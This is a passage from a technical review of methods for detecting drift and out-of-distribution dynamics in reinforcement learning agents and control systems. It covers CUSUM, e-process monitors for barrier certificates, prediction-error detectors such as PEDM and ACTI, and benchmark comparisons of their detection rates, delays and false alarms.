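The delay formula assumes a sudden change, but many machines wear out gradually. For a normally distributed sensor reading whose mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a simulated shift of 0.1 standard deviations that cannot be seen by eye, and a related test detects it after around 500 observations.

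If the mean instead moves by $c$ standard deviations per step, the expected evidence after $t$ steps is only about $c^2t^3/6$. Even a monitor given the form of the drift would need roughly $(6\ln\gamma/c^2)^{1/3}$ steps. For $c = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 100{,}000$, this is 410 steps, and the mean has then moved by 0.41 standard deviations. A sudden shift of that size would take about 140 steps to detect. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent data may adapt to the drift and never raise an alarm.

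### Feedback between the agent and the monitor

Responding to an alarm can make a later recovery undetectable. If the operator moves the robot to the safe route after an alarm at the ledge, the monitor gets no more data from the short route, as in the earlier railing example. If somebody then clears the gravel, the evidence per step is zero and the detection delay is infinite. The robot could make occasional test crossings, but each has an 18 per cent chance of a fall while the gravel remains. Confirming a recovery to the same standard of evidence would take about 140 crossings for a monitor that counts falls, during which the robot would fall about 26 times if the gravel were still there. A monitor that counts skids would need about 12 crossings, with about two falls. Inspecting the path with a camera would be safer.

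Feedback can also hide a fault. Suppose a valve in a cooling plant starts to let through 10 per cent less water. The controller opens the valve further, which keeps the room temperature on target. A monitor that reads only the temperature gets almost no evidence of the fault until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The drift may be harmless until then, but the plant has lost its reserve capacity. A monitor that also reads the controller's commands can detect the fault earlier, because the same valve setting now produces less cooling.

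The agent's behaviour may even cause the change, in which case the timing of the change depends on earlier data. Lorden's worst-case measure of delay covers this possibility. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, Moustakides showed that this measure equals the detection delay when an opponent watches the observations and chooses the worst moment for the change.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

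An operator may want to limit the chance of any false alarm during a normal run, which is a different requirement from a long average time between false alarms. Repeating an ordinary statistical test does not limit this chance. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, applied to 100 independent batches of normal data, has a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

An e-process solves the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step against the null hypothesis, the claim that nothing is wrong. The bets are designed so that the wealth never becomes negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ under the null hypothesis is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore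 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long it runs and however often it checks.

The running product of likelihood ratios $f_1/f_0$ is one such process. CUSUM in effect resets this product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The reset makes CUSUM quicker to detect a change after a long normal period, but it removes the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### Monitoring a barrier certificate

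Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use an e-process to check a safety argument while the system runs. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state $x$ and meets three conditions:

- $B(x)$ is never negative.
- $B(x)$ is at least 1 in every state outside the safe set.
- From any safe state, the expected value of $B$ at the next step is no higher than its present value.

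If all three hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set from a starting state $x_0$ is at most $B(x_0)$. In one of their test systems, the state is a single number, the safe set is $-1 < x < 1$, and the certificate is $B(x) = x^2$, so a run that starts at 0.4 has at most a 16 per cent chance of leaving. The bound can be loose, and in this system the state never leaves the safe set.

For complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as $B$. The third condition may then fail in states that the training data did not cover, or after the dynamics change. The monitor's null hypothesis is that the condition still holds on the running system:

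$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid \text{everything observed up to } t] \le B(x_t).$$

At each step the monitor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ and, after observing the next state, multiplies its wealth by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)].$$

If $B$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the stake is 5, the wealth grows by 10 per cent. The monitor must choose the stake before it sees the next state. The stake cannot exceed $1/B(x_t)$, so the wealth cannot become negative. Cao and colleagues' adaptive rule sets a higher stake when $B$ has recently been rising steadily, and a stake of zero when it has been falling. Older changes count for less, because otherwise an early fall in $B$ could mask a later rise.

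With a constant threshold of $1/\alpha$, the chance of a false alarm in an episode is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee requires that the monitor observe the state that $B$ takes as input and that the policy and certificate stay fixed during the episode. It does not require independent observations, a known new distribution or a separate set of normal data for choosing the threshold. The wealth returns to 1 at the start of each episode, so false alarms can accumulate over many episodes. An operator can divide $\alpha$ among the episodes, but this makes each episode's test less sensitive.

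A "false alarm" here means only an alarm raised while the barrier condition holds. An alarm therefore counts as correct whenever the condition fails, even if the system is in no danger or the certificate was wrong from the start. The monitor gives no guarantee about missed changes, and Cao and colleagues leave its detection power and delay to future work.

They also let the threshold vary during an episode. A threshold that starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$ preserves the guarantee but delays alarms. One that starts below $1/\alpha$ gives earlier alarms and weakens the guarantee. They prove that no fixed schedule can go below $1/\alpha$ at any step and still keep the limit of $\alpha$ in every case.

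### Experiments with the barrier monitor

Cao and colleagues first tested the monitor on small simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states and $\alpha = 0.05$. On two systems with valid certificates and a constant threshold, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent.

They then invalidated one of these certificates by adding a disturbance from step 100 onwards. With a threshold that started high, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm within 400 steps. None of the runs left the safe set, so the drift was harmless to safety. In a third system, whose learned certificate was invalid from the start, 43 per cent of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 23 per cent, so about half of the exits happened before any alarm.

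The most realistic experiment used a simulated robot arm controlled by a pre-trained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

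This stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180 faulty runs. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs. In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, just under two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

These results depended on a threshold that started low. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the chosen schedule, the theoretical upper bound on the false-alarm probability is about 27 per cent per episode. A constant threshold keeps this bound at 10 per cent, but with it 40 of the 180 runs were unsafe despite the stop. The monitor's certificate also used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of objects, and a real robot would have to estimate many of these. The stop prevented accidents but did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in 12 of the faulty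 runs without the stop and in 10 with it.

### A conformal guarantee for transition detectors

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee on missed changes, which the barrier monitor lacks. Their detector uses five neural networks trained on transitions from the training environment. Each network compresses the next state into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, using the current state as a guide. The reconstruction error should be small for familiar transitions and large for unfamiliar ones.

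The detector sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which compares a new score with scores from a calibration set. Prashant and colleagues collect reconstruction errors from further transitions in the training environment and set the threshold so that a fraction $\delta$ of these errors lies below it. The detector flags a transition as abnormal if none of the five errors is below the threshold. According to them, this guarantees that the detector catches a fraction $1-\delta$ of abnormal transitions.

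The calibration set contains only normal transitions, however, so it cannot show how large the errors on abnormal transitions will be. The claim needs the assumption that abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones. A change that makes the system more predictable, such as calmer wind, could violate this assumption. The claim also requires all five networks' errors to reach the threshold together. Even if the assumption holds for each network, with $\delta = 0.05$ each error could reach the threshold 95 per cent of the time while all five did so together only 75 per cent of the time.

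The same threshold causes many false alarms. With $\delta = 0.05$, 95 per cent of normal errors exceed the threshold, and the detector would flag at least 75 per cent of normal transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also leads to a high false-alarm rate, and they use five networks partly to reduce false alarms. Setting $\delta = 0.95$ would limit false alarms to about 5 per cent of normal transitions, but the claimed detection rate would also fall to 5 per cent.

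The calibration limits the rate of false alarms per transition, provided that new normal transitions resemble those in the calibration set. With a limit of 5 per cent, a normal run of 200 steps could still produce up to ten false alarms on average. Because the calibration data come from the training environment, the limit does not apply to a real system whose normal dynamics differ from the simulator's.

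Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated control tasks, changing physical settings such as gravity or randomly perturbing the agent's actions. Its average AUROC for these changes ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, higher than that of the two earlier transition-based detectors they compared it with. This suggests that reconstruction errors are useful for detecting changed dynamics. The experiments do not test the guarantee, because the results do not include the detection rate at any chosen $\delta$.

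## Simulation experiments: monitors that watch how the system responds to actions

CUSUM requires the probability of each observation under normal conditions. For falls beside a ledge, this is a single number. A machine with dozens of sensors has too many possible transitions to list, so engineers fit a dynamics model to records of normal operation. The monitor uses the model to predict the next state and treats persistently large prediction errors as evidence of drift.

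### How prediction-error monitoring works

Most of these monitors follow the same procedure:

1. Engineers run the fixed policy under normal conditions and record each state, action and next state.
2. They train the dynamics model on most of these records.
3. They compute the model's errors on the remaining records and set a threshold above most of them.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor predicts each next state, measures the error, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

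For example, suppose an agent cools a room by opening a chilled-water valve. The model has learned from normal data that the temperature changes by $0.5 - 0.02u$ °C in five minutes, where $u$ is the valve opening in per cent. The score is the average absolute value of the last three errors, and the threshold is 0.15 °C. After step 3 the pump weakens and the valve loses 30 per cent of its cooling effect, so the real change becomes $0.5 - 0.014u$, plus small random disturbances.

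| Step | Pump | Valve opening | Temperature before | Predicted next | Measured next | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 25% | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.05 | 0.05 | – |
| 2 | normal | 25% | 24.05 | 24.05 | 24.25 | 0.20 | – |
| 3 | normal | 30% | 24.25 | 24.15 | 24.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | weak | 25% | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | weak | 30% | 24.22 | 24.12 | 24.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
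| 6 | weak | 35% | 24.32 | 24.12 | 24.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

At step 2 somebody opens a door and the error jumps to 0.20, but the average stays below the threshold because the next error is small. After the pump weakens, the agent opens the valve further to hold the temperature. The errors then grow, because losing 30 per cent of the cooling matters more when the valve is wider open. The alarm comes at the end of step 6, three steps or 15 minutes after the pump weakened. By then the room is only 0.08 °C warmer than it was after the door opened, so a monitor that checked only the temperature would probably not have raised an alarm.

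### Prediction with and without the actions

Danesh and Fern built their 2021 monitor around a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which keeps a memory of earlier observations and learns the whole range of likely next readings instead of a single best guess. The monitor draws eight samples from each of five such models and uses their average distance from the actual reading as its score. It then accumulates the scores with CUSUM. The models learn how the agent and its environment normally behave together, without receiving the agent's actions as input.

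Danesh and Fern trained the monitor on 10,000 normal runs in each of seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. In the test runs, a sensor fault or a change in the dynamics began at a random moment. They avoided changes that would make the agent crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect.

RIQN's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 across the seven tasks for changed dynamics, and was about 0.98 or higher in six of them for sensor faults. The monitor detected changed dynamics with an average delay of three to seven steps, but it also raised alarms on 7 to 16 per cent of normal steps. Danesh and Fern concluded that false alarms would have to fall by orders of magnitude for practical use.

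They also tried predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead. This helped detect slowly worsening sensors, whose effect over one step is tiny, but gave no advantage for changed dynamics. Predicting further ahead also delays detection, because the monitor has to wait for the predicted moment before it can measure the error.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tests monitors that compute several versions of the agent's Q-values, or of its chosen action, and use the spread between them as the score. These monitors do not predict the next state. The versions come either from separately trained networks or from one network with randomly chosen parts switched off. The spread should be small in familiar states and larger in unfamiliar ones.

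They changed the physical settings far more than Danesh and Fern had, by factors of up to 10 for a pole on a cart and up to 20 for a swinging pendulum. They tested the monitors on versions in which the trained agent failed. The best AUROC was 0.99, for separately trained networks and a pole four times its usual length, but the average over five trials of that test was 0.88. On the pendulum, the averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, which is weak for such large changes. This is probably because the spread depends on the agent's state, and a heavier pendulum can still pass through familiar angles and speeds.

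*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) returned to prediction errors but included the agent's actions in the predictions. Its monitor, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), has five neural networks. Each takes the current state and action and outputs a mean and variance for every reading in the next state. The monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network, computes the squared error of each of the 1,000 samples, and uses the smallest error as its score.

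Taking the minimum prevents false alarms where the outcome is naturally variable, because the networks predict a wide range of outcomes there and one of the samples usually falls close to the actual outcome. The minimum also distinguished abnormal transitions from normal ones better than the mean, median or maximum. With enough samples, some would fall close to even an abnormal outcome, but Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 per network.

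They also tried using the spread of the samples alone as the score, without comparing the samples with the real next state. The AUROC on CartPole fell from 0.96 to 0.49. They suspect that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions on abnormal transitions.

For the main tests, they changed the mass of the simulated robot's body, altered its actions in three ways, or pushed it with a constant force. They called changes of about 1 per cent minor and changes of up to 100 per cent severe. Their figures for average AUROC were:

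| Task | PEDM, minor changes | PEDM, severe changes | RIQN, severe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Pusher (arm pushing an object) | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Reacher (arm reaching a target) | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The figures for RIQN need some caution because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on sensor faults. Still, CartPole shows why monitors should take actions into account. The policy corrected even severe disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2 per cent and the pole's movements stayed within their normal range. Monitors that used only the states therefore had little to detect. PEDM could detect that the same action now had a different effect, as in the valve example.

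Choosing a threshold was hard even when the AUROC was high. Haider and colleagues compared three thresholds: the mean error on normal data, the largest error on that data, and 1.5 times the largest. They judged each by its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal transitions that trigger an alarm. On all four tasks, 1.5 times the largest error scored lower than the largest error itself. The largest error scored higher than the mean on CartPole (0.92 against 0.62) but lower on HalfCheetah (0.60 against 0.83). HalfCheetah's runs are five times as long, so its normal data contained more extreme errors, which made the largest error too high a threshold.

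### Patterns over many steps

A monitor that scores each transition separately can miss a change in how errors are correlated over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dust on a robot's camera, which causes similar errors in successive images, whereas ordinary sensor noise varies randomly from one image to the next. The errors from dust may each be small, but together they can push the robot steadily in the wrong direction.

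The experiments used agents trained in environments with random noise. Partway through each test run, the noise changed so that each value depended on an earlier one, while the overall noise level stayed the same. In some tests the noise affected only the observations, and in others it altered the state itself and therefore the dynamics.

Their monitor, DEXTER, summarises the last ten values of each sensor reading with many statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the scores with CUSUM and sets its threshold so that about 1 per cent of normal runs trigger an alarm. Neither version uses the agent's actions.

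When the correlated noise altered the dynamics, DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 11 of 12 settings. PEDM averaged 0.57, barely better than chance. DEXTER was good on CartPole (0.73 to 0.88) but poor on Reacher (0.51 to 0.70). On Reacher, DEXTER+C took 61 to 199 steps to raise an alarm in runs of about 200 steps.

Nasvytis and colleagues repeated some of the tests from the PEDM study. For severe changes on CartPole, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.90, against at most 0.71 for DEXTER. With CUSUM added, PEDM raised the alarm within about three steps on average, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. For minor changes, DEXTER usually did better. The researchers attribute the difference to DEXTER having to collect a window of observations first. That explains why DEXTER was slow, but not why its AUROC on CartPole was lower for severe changes than for minor ones of the same kind.

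In the same tests, a high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. On Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes. In three of those four, the version with CUSUM took more than 190 steps on average, so it usually raised no alarm before the run ended. Its scores separated normal from abnormal steps well, but the accumulated score rarely reached the threshold.

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, a 2025 paper, compares whole paths without training a dynamics model. It treats each run as a sequence of states and measures the edit distance between runs, which is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. In its main test, an agent crosses a five-by-five maze. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The best path visits eight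 cells. If the agent slips down on its second move and then follows its policy to the goal, its path also has eight cells but differs in two of them, so the edit distance is 2.

The researchers generated 1,000 runs with the original transition probabilities and more runs after adding random noise to those probabilities. They compared the edit distances using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. With a policy that always takes the same action in a given cell, the basic edit distance differed significantly at all four noise levels. But the average did not rise steadily with the noise. It was 2.65 cells without drift, 2.19 at the second noise level and 3.05 at the third. The second noise level brought the agent's paths closer to the best one. The distance can therefore show that the environment has changed, but not how large or harmful the change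 is.

The paper reports no false alarms in ten comparisons without drift for each measure. If the comparisons are independent, that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26 per cent. The method also needs a batch of completed runs, so it suits a weekly check better than stopping a robot before it falls.

A second experiment increased gravity in CartPole from 3.0 to 4.4 in small steps, and several measures detected most of the increases. However, the researchers trained a new agent for each value of gravity, so the policy changed along with the dynamics. Either change could have caused the differences in behaviour, so the experiment does not show how well the method detects drift under a fixed policy.

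### Comparing a transition with its reversal

A large prediction error can also mean that a transition is hard to predict even under normal conditions, such as when a robot's foot hits the ground. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct for this with a second model that runs backwards. The forward model predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and action $a$. The reverse model starts from the next state and the same action and works out the state before. The monitor, ACTI, computes the difference

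$$i = \log q_{\text{forward}}(s' \mid s, a) - \log q_{\text{reverse}}(s \mid s', a),$$

where each $q$ is the probability density that a model gives to what happened. If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the two terms should roughly cancel.

The monitor then subtracts from $i$ its average value at that step of a normal run, divides by the normal spread, and takes the absolute value. Its final score is the average of these values over the last 20 steps.

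Mittag and colleagues compared ACTI with 14 other detectors in six simulated tasks, using ten separately trained policies in each. They compared every score after a fault with the score at the same step of a twin run without the fault. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. It was also much faster, typically taking 1.7 microseconds to compute a score, against 222 microseconds for PEDM and 18 milliseconds for DEXTER. DEXTER would be too slow for a robot that acts 100 times a second.

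Mittag and colleagues tested a version that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC did not differ significantly from ACTI's, so the improvement did not come from the reversal. The forward version also raised alarms about two steps sooner. They recommend it, and suggest that subtracting the normal value at each step already corrects for much of the difficulty that the reverse model was meant to remove.

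The tests of individual components show what did help:

- Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for changes of medium severity, but added four steps of delay.
- Calibrating each step of the run separately, instead of using one average for all steps, raised the AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by 16 steps.
- Including the actions raised the AUROC by 0.010 and cut the delay by six steps. The gain was probably small because these policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the state already reveals most of the action.

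Calibrating each step separately suits tasks that always start in a similar way. A cooling plant runs continuously and has no first step, but engineers could calibrate by hour of the day instead.

The headline score is weak evidence of how well the monitors detect changed dynamics, because it covers only four faults. Three corrupt recorded observations after the run has finished, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues reported most dynamics changes separately because they could not produce them reliably in every task. In three of the simulated robots, for instance, large changes made the simulation numerically unstable. ACTI's results on the dynamics changes varied widely. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 when they scaled every change of state in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. When the change affected only certain actions in the same task, no detector exceeded 0.65.

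The twin runs also suggest that some AUROC figures from the earlier studies may partly reflect how far a run had progressed. The experiments with RIQN, PEDM and DEXTER compared later steps with earlier ones, and scores can rise or fall during a normal run. When Mittag and colleagues made the same comparison in fault-free runs, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI but not DEXTER, seemed to detect a fault.

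### When a large error does no harm

Prediction errors also rise when drift is benign. In the cooling example, suppose a new pump increases the valve's cooling effect by 50 per cent. The agent can then hold the temperature with the valve only about 17 per cent open. At that setting the room cools by about 0.17 °C more per step than the model predicts, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the cooling has improved.

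Haider and colleagues reply that detection tends to improve as the harm grows. In their tests, minor changes reduced the agent's reward by at most 1 per cent, and they consider it acceptable to miss them. When they pushed the Reacher arm with increasing force, PEDM detected the push well even while the loss of reward was small. They concede that the dynamics can change drastically without affecting the reward, and they deliberately excluded such cases. Their evidence therefore shows that prediction errors rise with harm in tasks where larger changes tend to do more damage, but it cannot show how many alarms a monitor would raise about harmless changes.

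The CartPole results partly fill this gap. Severe disturbances in CartPole reduced the reward by 2 per cent, yet PEDM detected them almost perfectly. An operator might call these detections false alarms, although the policy may be less able to handle the next disturbance, as with the faulty valve in the previous section.

The reverse case, in which a small error accompanies great harm, is more serious. In the earlier example of the machine that develops a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently, 99 per cent of transitions remain normal until the breakdown. PEDM also weights every reading in the state equally, so it would respond more strongly to a large change in an irrelevant sensor than to a slight movement towards a ledge.

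The exact form of the simulation lemma suggests weighting each prediction error by how much it changes the value of the next state, so that an error in an irrelevant sensor gets zero weight. None of the prediction-error monitors described here does this, and the weights would depend on the agent's value estimates, which may be wrong after drift. A simpler approach is to check the reward and safety records after an alarm, before changing the policy.

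### Recalibration on early real data

A monitor that uses the simulator as its baseline may raise an alarm on the first day because of the sim-to-real gap. The experiments in this section avoid this problem because they train and test the model in the same simulator. Nasvytis and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and call for tests in which the monitor moves from a simulator to a real system.

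The first alarm is arguably correct, since the policy came from the same simulator and a large error is a sign that the policy may be unsuitable too. But an alarm that never stops cannot reveal later drift, and operators will eventually switch it off. They first need to decide whether the gap between the simulator and the real environment is harmful. If it is not, they can recalibrate the monitor on early real data.

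The quickest way to stop the simulator's errors from triggering alarms is to keep its model and raise the threshold above the errors from the first weeks of operation. The monitor can then miss a fault that cancels the simulator's error. In the office building described earlier, the simulator predicted temperatures that were too high because heat lamps had replaced the students. If the cooling system had weakened, the rooms would have warmed toward the predicted temperatures, and the monitor's score would have fallen as the fault developed.

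Engineers can instead retrain the dynamics model on the early real data, which removes the known gap from its predictions, but collecting enough data takes time. Haider and colleagues trained PEDM and set its threshold on 50 normal runs, or 10,000 steps for CartPole. A plant that records a reading every five minutes would need nearly 35 days to collect that many. A larger plant with more sensors may need far more data, and a month of winter data would not cover hot weather. In the meantime, the operator has only the simulator's model with a loose threshold, or a fallback controller.

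Retraining the model can also hide a fault. If the pump is already weak when data collection starts, the model learns $0.5 - 0.014u$ as the normal response. Its errors become small and the alarm stops, although the policy still relies on the pump being as strong as it was in the simulator. An inspection before the calibration period could find such a fault. The engineers can also keep the original model and compare its predictions with the new one's. A 30 per cent difference in the valve's effect would give them a specific part to check.

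Repeated recalibration can also hide a gradual fault. Suppose the pump loses 1 per cent of its remaining effect each week and the engineers retrain the model every weekend. Each week's loss adds about 0.005 °C to the prediction error, far below the threshold of 0.15. After a year the pump has lost 41 per cent of its effect without causing an alarm. A second monitor that keeps the first accepted model would detect the accumulated loss. It would also raise more alarms for seasonal changes and planned repairs, so somebody would have to review each change before making it part of the baseline.

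## Simulation experiments: eight detectors compared on one task

Most studies in the previous section introduced a detector and compared it with a few others. OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite that supplied the drift examples in the background section, applies eight detectors to the same nine faults in LunarLander. The detector that best separated faulty from normal flight was also the slowest to raise an alarm.

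### How the benchmark works

Mittag and colleagues trained one policy to land the spacecraft and then kept it fixed. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers (the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground) and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. They fitted every detector to the same 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then recorded 20 flights for each fault. The fault always began at step 166, which left 334 steps to raise an alarm. They counted a flight without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps.

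The researchers added five kinds of sensor fault to recordings of normal flights: random noise, readings that drop to zero, values shuffled in time, a jump in the average and spread, and readings that arrive up to ten steps late. The flight is identical with and without the fault, so any difference in a detector's score comes from the corrupted readings.

The other four faults are a stuck engine and three changes in the dynamics: one sudden, one gradual, and one limited to steps when the main engine fires. The researchers applied these four while the simulation was running, because an edited recording cannot show how the policy would react to them.

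The policy never saw the corrupted readings in the edited recordings, whereas on a real machine it would have acted on them. Nasvytis and colleagues avoided this problem by feeding the noisy readings to the agent during the run. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detector scored at least 0.997 on four of the five sensor faults, but this shows only that the edited recordings look unusual.

### The results

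| Detector | What a high score means | Mean AUROC | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | the next state is far from the dynamics models' predictions | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | recent averages, trends and correlations are unusual | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | the data point is rare in normal flight | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
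| Ensemble disagreement | several models make different predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | a network compresses and reconstructs the data badly | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | the data point is far from the normal average, given the normal spread | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | the path is quickly leaving the most similar normal path | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
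| CUSUM | deviations of one statistic have added up | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

Each figure is an average over the nine faults. The fourth column uses a threshold that catches 95 per cent of abnormal steps. At that threshold, a detector no better than chance would also flag about 95 per cent of normal steps.

CUSUM's poor AUROC is consistent with the theory described earlier. CUSUM is optimal when it adds up likelihood ratios between known distributions, but this version adds up deviations of a single chosen statistic.

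### Ranking well and alarming in time

PEDM's long delay comes from its threshold. Most of the detectors set their threshold at a high percentile of their scores on normal data, but PEDM uses the highest score on normal flights held back for validation. A single unusual step in those flights can therefore set the threshold for every later flight.

Suppose the prediction error is between 1 and 2 while the craft is in the air but jumps to 9 when its legs hit the ground. An engine fault then raises the errors in the air to between 3 and 5. Every faulty score in the air exceeds the normal score at the same step, so the AUROC for those steps is 1. But with a threshold of 9, the monitor raises no alarm. A threshold of 2.5 would catch the fault at once but would also raise a false alarm at every normal landing.

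The threshold could instead vary during the flight, staying at 2.5 in the air and rising around the time of landing. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, sets thresholds of this kind from successful runs held back for calibration. The method needs runs that follow a similar schedule, because a craft that landed 50 steps early would cause a false alarm.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) concludes that good ranking and a correct false-alarm rate need separate mechanisms, because changing a threshold does not change the order of the scores. The same difficulty arises in image classification, where *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the usual metrics for taking little account of the threshold.

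Some published AUROC figures are an even worse guide to how an alarm would perform. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. A detector whose scores fall after a fault can therefore get a high figure, even though an alarm triggered by high scores would not go off.

PEDM would raise alarms sooner with a lower threshold, but the benchmark gives only a rough idea of how many more false alarms this would cause. The threshold that detects 95 per cent of abnormal steps flags 38 per cent of normal steps, too many for an operator to accept. A monitor does not need to detect that many abnormal steps, since one above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. The researchers also calculated this threshold from the scores of abnormal steps, which an operator would not have in advance.

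A threshold chosen on normal data may also fail under new conditions. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) evaluated monitors for simulated robot arms. The researchers set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. On tasks outside the monitor's training data, the false-alarm rate was 26.5 per cent.

### When a short delay means little

The detector using time-series features had an average delay of 49 steps, compared with 272 for PEDM, but some of its early alarms may be false. When readings arrived late, its AUROC was only 0.533, close to chance, yet it raised an alarm after an average of 73 steps. The alarm took about as long under gradual drift (81 steps), where its AUROC was 0.799, so at least some of those alarms may have been coincidences.

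A monitor that raised alarms at random on 1 per cent of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of seven of the eight detectors, but it would also raise about five false alarms in every normal flight of 500 steps. To compare delays fairly, all the detectors would need the same false-alarm rate, but OOD-RL-Bench sets each threshold by the detector's own rule.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures detection delay, false alarms before a change, and repeated alarms after it. One method in its experiments detected a change earlier than the others but also raised roughly 300 alarms before and after it.

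### Results for changed dynamics

Five of the nine faults affect only sensors, so the averages can mislead an operator concerned mainly with drift. PEDM ranked first on all three changes in the dynamics.

| Change in dynamics | PEDM: AUROC | PEDM: normal steps flagged at 95% detection | PEDM: delay | Time-series features: AUROC | Time-series features: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 0.899 | 27 |
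| Gradual | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 0.799 | 81 |
| Main engine only | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 0.489 | 225 |

The benchmark's strongest case for preferring time-series features over PEDM is the sudden change, where they gave almost as good a ranking and raised the alarm 270 steps earlier.

The gradual drift reached full strength after 200 steps and stayed there for the last 134 steps of each flight. PEDM's detection delay still averaged 326 steps, only eight fewer than if it had never raised an alarm. A single alarm in the 20 flights could account for that difference.

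When the change affected only the main engine, PEDM's average delay equalled the maximum, so it raised essentially no alarms. CUSUM was the fastest detector for this fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its alarms had little to do with the fault.

The AUROC for this fault is low partly because of how the benchmark labels the data. It counts every step after step 166 as abnormal, including steps when the main engine is off and the dynamics are normal. If the policy fired the main engine on a quarter of steps, a detector that recognised every altered transition and scored all other steps at random would have an AUROC of about 0.63. PEDM could therefore be detecting the altered transitions fairly well despite its AUROC of 0.636. To find out, the researchers would have to separately score the steps when the main engine is on.

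Kernel density was best at detecting the stuck engine, with an AUROC of 0.919 and a delay of 45 steps. The fault quickly took the craft into unusual states, and the detector responded to those. Mittag and colleagues caution that it did not identify the engine as the cause. PEDM received the action the policy commanded, not the one the engine carried out, so it too could detect the fault only through its effect on the next state.

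### How detection depends on severity

Mittag and colleagues repeated the sudden change at five severities, using PEDM and 20 flights for each.

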